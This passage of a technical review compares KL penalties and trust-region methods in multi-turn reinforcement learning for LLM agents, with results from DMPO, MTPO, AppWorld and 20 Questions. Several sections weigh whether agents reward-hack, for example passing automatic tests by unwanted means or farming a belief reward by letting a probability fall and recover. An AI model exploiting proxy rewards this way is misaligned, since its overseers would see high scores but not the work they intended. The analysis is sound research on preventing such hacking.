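Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three simulated environments: WebShop, where an agent shops for products that match a description; ScienceWorld, where it carries out elementary science experiments; and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks through text commands. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on expert sessions and used the fine-tuned models as reference models. Each training pair consisted of a preferred session, taken from the expert sessions, and a rejected session generated by a fine-tuned model.

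In the noisy setting, some rejected sessions contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table gives the average task reward, in percent, over three random seeds. "Seen" tasks resemble the training tasks, unlike "unseen" tasks.

| Test set | Llama, DPO | Llama, DMPO | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 60.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
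| ScienceWorld, unseen | 57.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 47.4 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 54.0 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average gain across all ten was only 0.6 points. The largest difference was on seen ALFWorld tasks, where Llama scored 4.1 points lower with DMPO, or about six of the 140 test tasks. Mistral also scored lower on these tasks, but the drop is well within the variation between seeds, as are some of DMPO's gains.

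In the clean setting, the researchers removed the noisy sessions and used Llama to compare DMPO with Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization, which repeatedly collects new sessions and trains on them with DPO. DMPO scored 70.1% against 69.8% on WebShop, 72.4% against 68.5% on seen ScienceWorld tasks, and 61.7% against 61.1% on unseen ones.

On WebShop, both models did best with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ in the noisy setting and a larger one in the clean setting. A small $\gamma$ gives late turns almost no weight in the loss, which helps when the rejected sessions end in repetition. On ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the noisy sessions got longer, while DMPO's was more stable. Both results fit an explanation of DMPO's gains based on which turns provide useful training data, and this explanation doesn't require the agent to stay closer to the reference policy's occupancy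 measure.

The experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking, because they scored agents on the environments' own rewards and had no separate measure of behaviour that those rewards might miss.

### A KL penalty over whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg, Lang and colleagues train a model from preferences between complete conversations. They argue that judging turns one at a time can be misleading. For example, a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until later turns show it was part of a successful strategy.

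Their method does not assume that preferences come from a reward. It looks for a policy that does at least as well as any other in direct comparisons, after a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a conversation from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, the penalised comparison is

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

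Here each KL divergence compares distributions over whole conversations, so it equals the expected sum of the action KLs. It remains an action penalty even if the state is a summary of earlier tool results, as Lang and colleagues suggest for tool use, because the divergence still compares the full sequence of states and actions.

Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) estimates the value of each response as the chance that the finished conversation wins, minus $\alpha$ times the KL on the current and later turns. A response therefore has a lower value if it leads to states where the trained and reference policies act differently. In the practical version, the loss contains the KL for the current turn, and the estimated value includes the KL for later turns. Together they supply both parts of the penalty's gradient at the turn level, including the changed-prefix part that token-level losses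 omit.

The theoretical version combines this penalty with a trust region. Each update has the form

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\alpha\eta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}^{\,1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $Q$ is the estimated value of the response. The factor $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ limits the size of the step, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ pulls the policy back towards its starting point on every update. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium. In the practical version they dropped the term for the old policy, on the grounds that the reference penalty already provided stability.

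They tested the method on Education Dialogue, a simulated task in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with particular learning habits. Google's Gemini Ultra model supplied the preferences, and the researchers trained a smaller preference model to imitate its judgements for use during training. Gemini Ultra then compared conversations from the trained models. The table gives win rates for models based on T5, an earlier Google language model. For MTPO, it shows results from a variant that mixes the current policy with the reference policy when generating comparisons.

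| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against supervised model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant against supervised model | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO variant against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Feedback on whole conversations helped, especially for the larger model, and direct preferences helped further. A second task simulated a car dealer trying to get a high price. Over five seeds, training directly on the sale price gave an average reward of 58.4. RLHF with a learned reward model did worse, at 53.2, while MTPO with a learned preference model did about the same, at 58.6.

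The trained teachers also beat the supervised model under Gemini Ultra's own judgement, so optimising the smaller preference model did not lead to reward hacking. But the main comparisons vary the feedback and the algorithm, not the KL penalty, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty prevented hacking or whether the preference model was accurate enough without it.

### Long training runs with and without a reference penalty

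In AppWorld, an agent writes and runs Python code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps, and automatic tests check the final state. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 90 of these tasks. The agent received a reward of 1 only if every test passed. Its sessions averaged about 42 turns and 11,000 tokens.

The KL penalty used the $k_3$ estimator in the loss with a coefficient of 0.0001. Training made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. Runs with and without the penalty were almost identical for the first half of training. After about 70 of the 90 updates, the entropy of the unpenalised policy collapsed, meaning that it concentrated its probability on very few next tokens. Its validation score levelled off at 81.6%, while the penalised run reached 87.3%. The unpenalised run's gradient norm, which measures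 the size of the update signal, was about 47,000 at the end, compared with 0.014 for the full recipe.

The researchers also changed other parts of the recipe, one at a time. Each row below comes from a single training run, and the test score averages four evaluations of the resulting model.

| Change from the full recipe | Entropy at the end | Training reward | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 0.997 | 79.5% |
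| Partial credit for tests passed | 0.194 | 0.999 | 77.7% |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 0.984 | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 0.156 | 0.931 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.036 | 0.946 | 62.1% |

Removing the penalty lowered performance by 7 points. Pu and colleagues estimate the standard error from evaluation at about 0.5 points, so evaluation noise can't explain the difference, but they didn't repeat training runs to measure how much results vary by chance. The run in the last row suggests that the penalty isn't always sufficient, since it kept the same KL coefficient and its entropy fell just as far. Making two updates per batch also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, so we can't say which change caused the collapse.

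Despite its small coefficient of 0.0001, the KL penalty mattered late in training but not earlier, possibly because most tasks had stopped giving a reward signal by then. GRPO scores each attempt relative to others at the same task, so a task gives no reward signal when every attempt succeeds. By the end of the full run, the training reward was 0.997, which is about nine failures in 2,880 attempts. At least 80 of the 90 tasks therefore gave no reward signal, and their only gradient came from the KL penalty.

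The estimator may also have helped. With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, which strongly penalises removing options that the reference policy often uses and so would tend to preserve entropy. The result is therefore better evidence for a forward KL penalty than for the intended penalty in the usual RLHF objective.

A larger KL coefficient, 0.001, did not prevent collapse when Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a single-turn arithmetic game. As in AppWorld, GRPO made one update per batch. Without a KL penalty, training collapsed within 800 updates. In one run with the penalty, the reward fell to zero around update 900. The penalty may have delayed the collapse, but they tested no other coefficient with GRPO.

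The number of updates helps reconcile these two results. The penalised AppWorld run lasted only 90 updates, a tenth as many as the Countdown run made before it failed. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the AppWorld run used a higher learning rate and much larger batches, but a longer AppWorld run might also have collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty limits the average change while missing individual updates that move the policy unusually far. For a small change $\delta$ in the probability of an outcome whose probability is $p$, they prove that the smallest possible KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about

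$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change in $p$ produces a KL divergence 25 times as large when $p = 0.99$ as when $p = 0.5$. The proposed alternative skips responses whose average token probability under the model is already high, above about 0.86. This kept training stable without a reference model, whereas skipping the same proportion of responses at random made it collapse within 100 steps.

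In a third study, the penalty made no noticeable difference. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. Success rates on the training words were similar throughout training with and without a KL term. Other features of the setup may have limited drift. They started from a supervised model and used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Games also lasted at most 20 turns, about half the AppWorld average.

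### Collapse and reward hacking

Reward hacking is harder to notice than the collapse in Countdown. There, the training reward fell to zero, so anyone watching the run would notice the problem, whereas during reward hacking the training reward stays high or keeps rising.

The AppWorld run without a penalty does not show reward hacking either. The trained agent completed 72.5% of test tasks, compared with 22.8% for the original model under the same limits on turns and tokens. However, the test score came from the same kind of automatic check as the training reward, so an agent that had learned to pass these checks by unwanted means would have scored well on both.

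The partial-credit run comes closer to a test of reward hacking, because the agent earned reward for the fraction of tests it passed, while the evaluation required it to pass all of them. Its evaluation score was only 1.8 points below that of the full recipe. But this run kept the KL penalty, and no variant combined partial credit with its removal, so we can't tell whether the penalty prevented the agent from hacking the partial-credit reward.

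The 20 Questions experiment also used an imperfect proxy. Auzina and colleagues rewarded the agent for winning and for each question that increased the probability it assigned to the secret word. They ignored decreases, so an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by asking questions that made this probability fall and then recover. But the share of repeated questions fell during training and success on new words improved, so the agents did not appear to exploit the proxy in this way.

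Training did collapse when the researchers gave the belief reward too much weight. Winning was worth 2 points, while the raw belief reward for a single question could reach about 24. One question could therefore earn up to about 2.4 points at the recommended weight of 0.1, and about 12 at 0.5, the lowest weight at which training collapsed. Comparing runs with and without a KL penalty at 0.5 would be more informative about reward hacking than making the same comparison at a weight where the belief reward already works well as a proxy.

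None of these experiments compares an action penalty with an occupancy penalty on merged states. The comparison of DPO with DMPO comes closest, but both losses penalise actions. AppWorld would be a practical setting for this comparison because its tests already inspect the state of the apps. The merged state would need to include more than those tests check. Researchers would also need a separate measure of unwanted changes and would have to put both penalties in the reward, so that each could discourage actions with harmful later effects.

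### How per-token limits restrict the visited histories

Related work on trust regions studies how much an agent's histories can change if we limit the change in each token's distribution. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the policy being updated with the copy that generated the training data. The two can differ because the copy is out of date, or because the text-generation software rounds numbers differently from the training software.

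Rounding can greatly change the probability of even a single token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its internal networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which networks it uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which this lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

They measure the change in visited contexts (the text before each token) with total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that at every context, the two policies' next-token distributions have a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$ and a KL divergence of at most $\delta$. After $n$ tokens, the distance between their context distributions is at most

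$$\min\left(1,\; n\epsilon,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}n\delta}\right).$$

The first of the two growing terms adds up the largest possible change at each token. The second adds up the KL divergences and then applies Pinsker's inequality, so it grows only with the square root of the length. With a KL limit of 0.0001 nats per token, which implies $\epsilon \le 0.0071$, the two terms give:

| Tokens written | Adding up total variation | Adding up KL |
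|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 11,000 | 1 | 0.74 |

Over an AppWorld session of average length, even this strict limit allows the agent to reach some set of histories 74 percentage points more often. This is the worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller.

The inequality holds for any two policies, including the trained and reference policies. If their summed action KL is $K$ nats, the distance between their distributions over histories is at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. Merging histories can't increase this distance, so a summed KL of 0.02 nats ensures that the chance of reaching any particular set of repository states changes by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 percentage points and so doesn't limit the change. An action penalty can control occupancy in this way, but only if it keeps the KL so low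 that it also prevents most useful learning.

Li and colleagues use the limit on context drift to bound an error in policy updates. The error arises because the training program estimates an update's benefit on contexts that the older copy of the policy visited, but the updated policy will visit somewhat different ones. The table gives their bounds on this error for a 4,096-token response, a KL limit of 0.0001 nats per token, and rewards between 0 and 1.

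| Information used | Growth with length $T$ | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest per-token change, added up | $T^2$ | 1,677 |
| Largest per-token KL, with Pinsker's inequality | $T^{3/2}$ | 35.0 |
| Also a total KL of 0.01 nats for the response | $T$ | 8.2 |
| Also direct measurements of total variation | $T$ | 4.1 |

They dismiss the first bound as useless because it is far larger than the maximum reward of 1. The last bound is 409 times smaller but still four times the maximum reward. At this length, the bound in the second row would fall below 1 only if the per-token KL stayed below about three millionths of a nat.

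Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the policies differ too much at any token. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems was stable with this method but became less stable with ordinary PPO clipping. The experiments allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.05 nats per token, 500 times the limit in the numerical example, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't explain the stability.

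Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The error bound applies to the policy pair only if the limit holds at every context, in which case the method excludes nothing. They recommend using the share of accepted responses as a warning sign and filtering out responses that would produce extreme updates.

The method also tends to reject long responses, because they have more tokens that could exceed the limit. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding it, the method would reject 34% of 4,096-token responses and 67% of 11,000-token agent sessions. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

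Their analysis also shows why limiting the average KL isn't enough. Suppose the policies differ by 1 nat in one context and agree everywhere else. If the older copy reaches that context with probability $p$, the total KL is $p$ nats, which can be arbitrarily small even though the policies are very different in that context. Similarly, a penalty on average KL against the reference policy can stay small despite a large change in a rare situation.

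For agents, Ren and colleagues use their occupancy measure for each turn to derive a bound in terms of turns. If the total variation distance between the new and old policies' complete messages is at most $\alpha$ on every turn, the true improvement over $N$ turns is at least the estimated improvement minus

$$2A\,N(N-1)\,\alpha^2,$$

where $A$ limits how much one message can change the expected reward. With $A = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this deduction is 0.02 for 10 turns, 0.49 for 50 and 8.0 for 200. The bound is useful for short sessions, but the quadratic growth makes it useless for very long ones.

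Estimating the improvement separately for each token adds another deduction to the bound, because changes to earlier tokens in a message alter the prefixes of later ones. Suppose messages have up to 300 tokens, and we divide a KL limit of 0.0002 nats per message equally among the tokens. Over 50 turns, the bound then subtracts a further 3.0, six times the deduction for the turns. This is a reason to measure policy change over complete messages.

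Ren and colleagues' algorithm clips the probability ratio of the whole message, because clipping each token's ratio separately can miss a large change in the message's probability. If each of 300 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.001, which is inside a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.2, but the message ratio is about 1.35, which is outside it. Ren and colleagues report improvements over other training methods on search, tool-use and automation tasks. Their algorithm also changes how credit is divided among turns and tokens, so these results don't show how much message-level clipping helps on its own.

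Both bounds limit the policy's distance from a recent copy of itself, not from the reference policy. If each of 90 updates moves the distribution of histories by at most 0.01 in total variation, the final distribution can still be 0.9 away from the starting model's.
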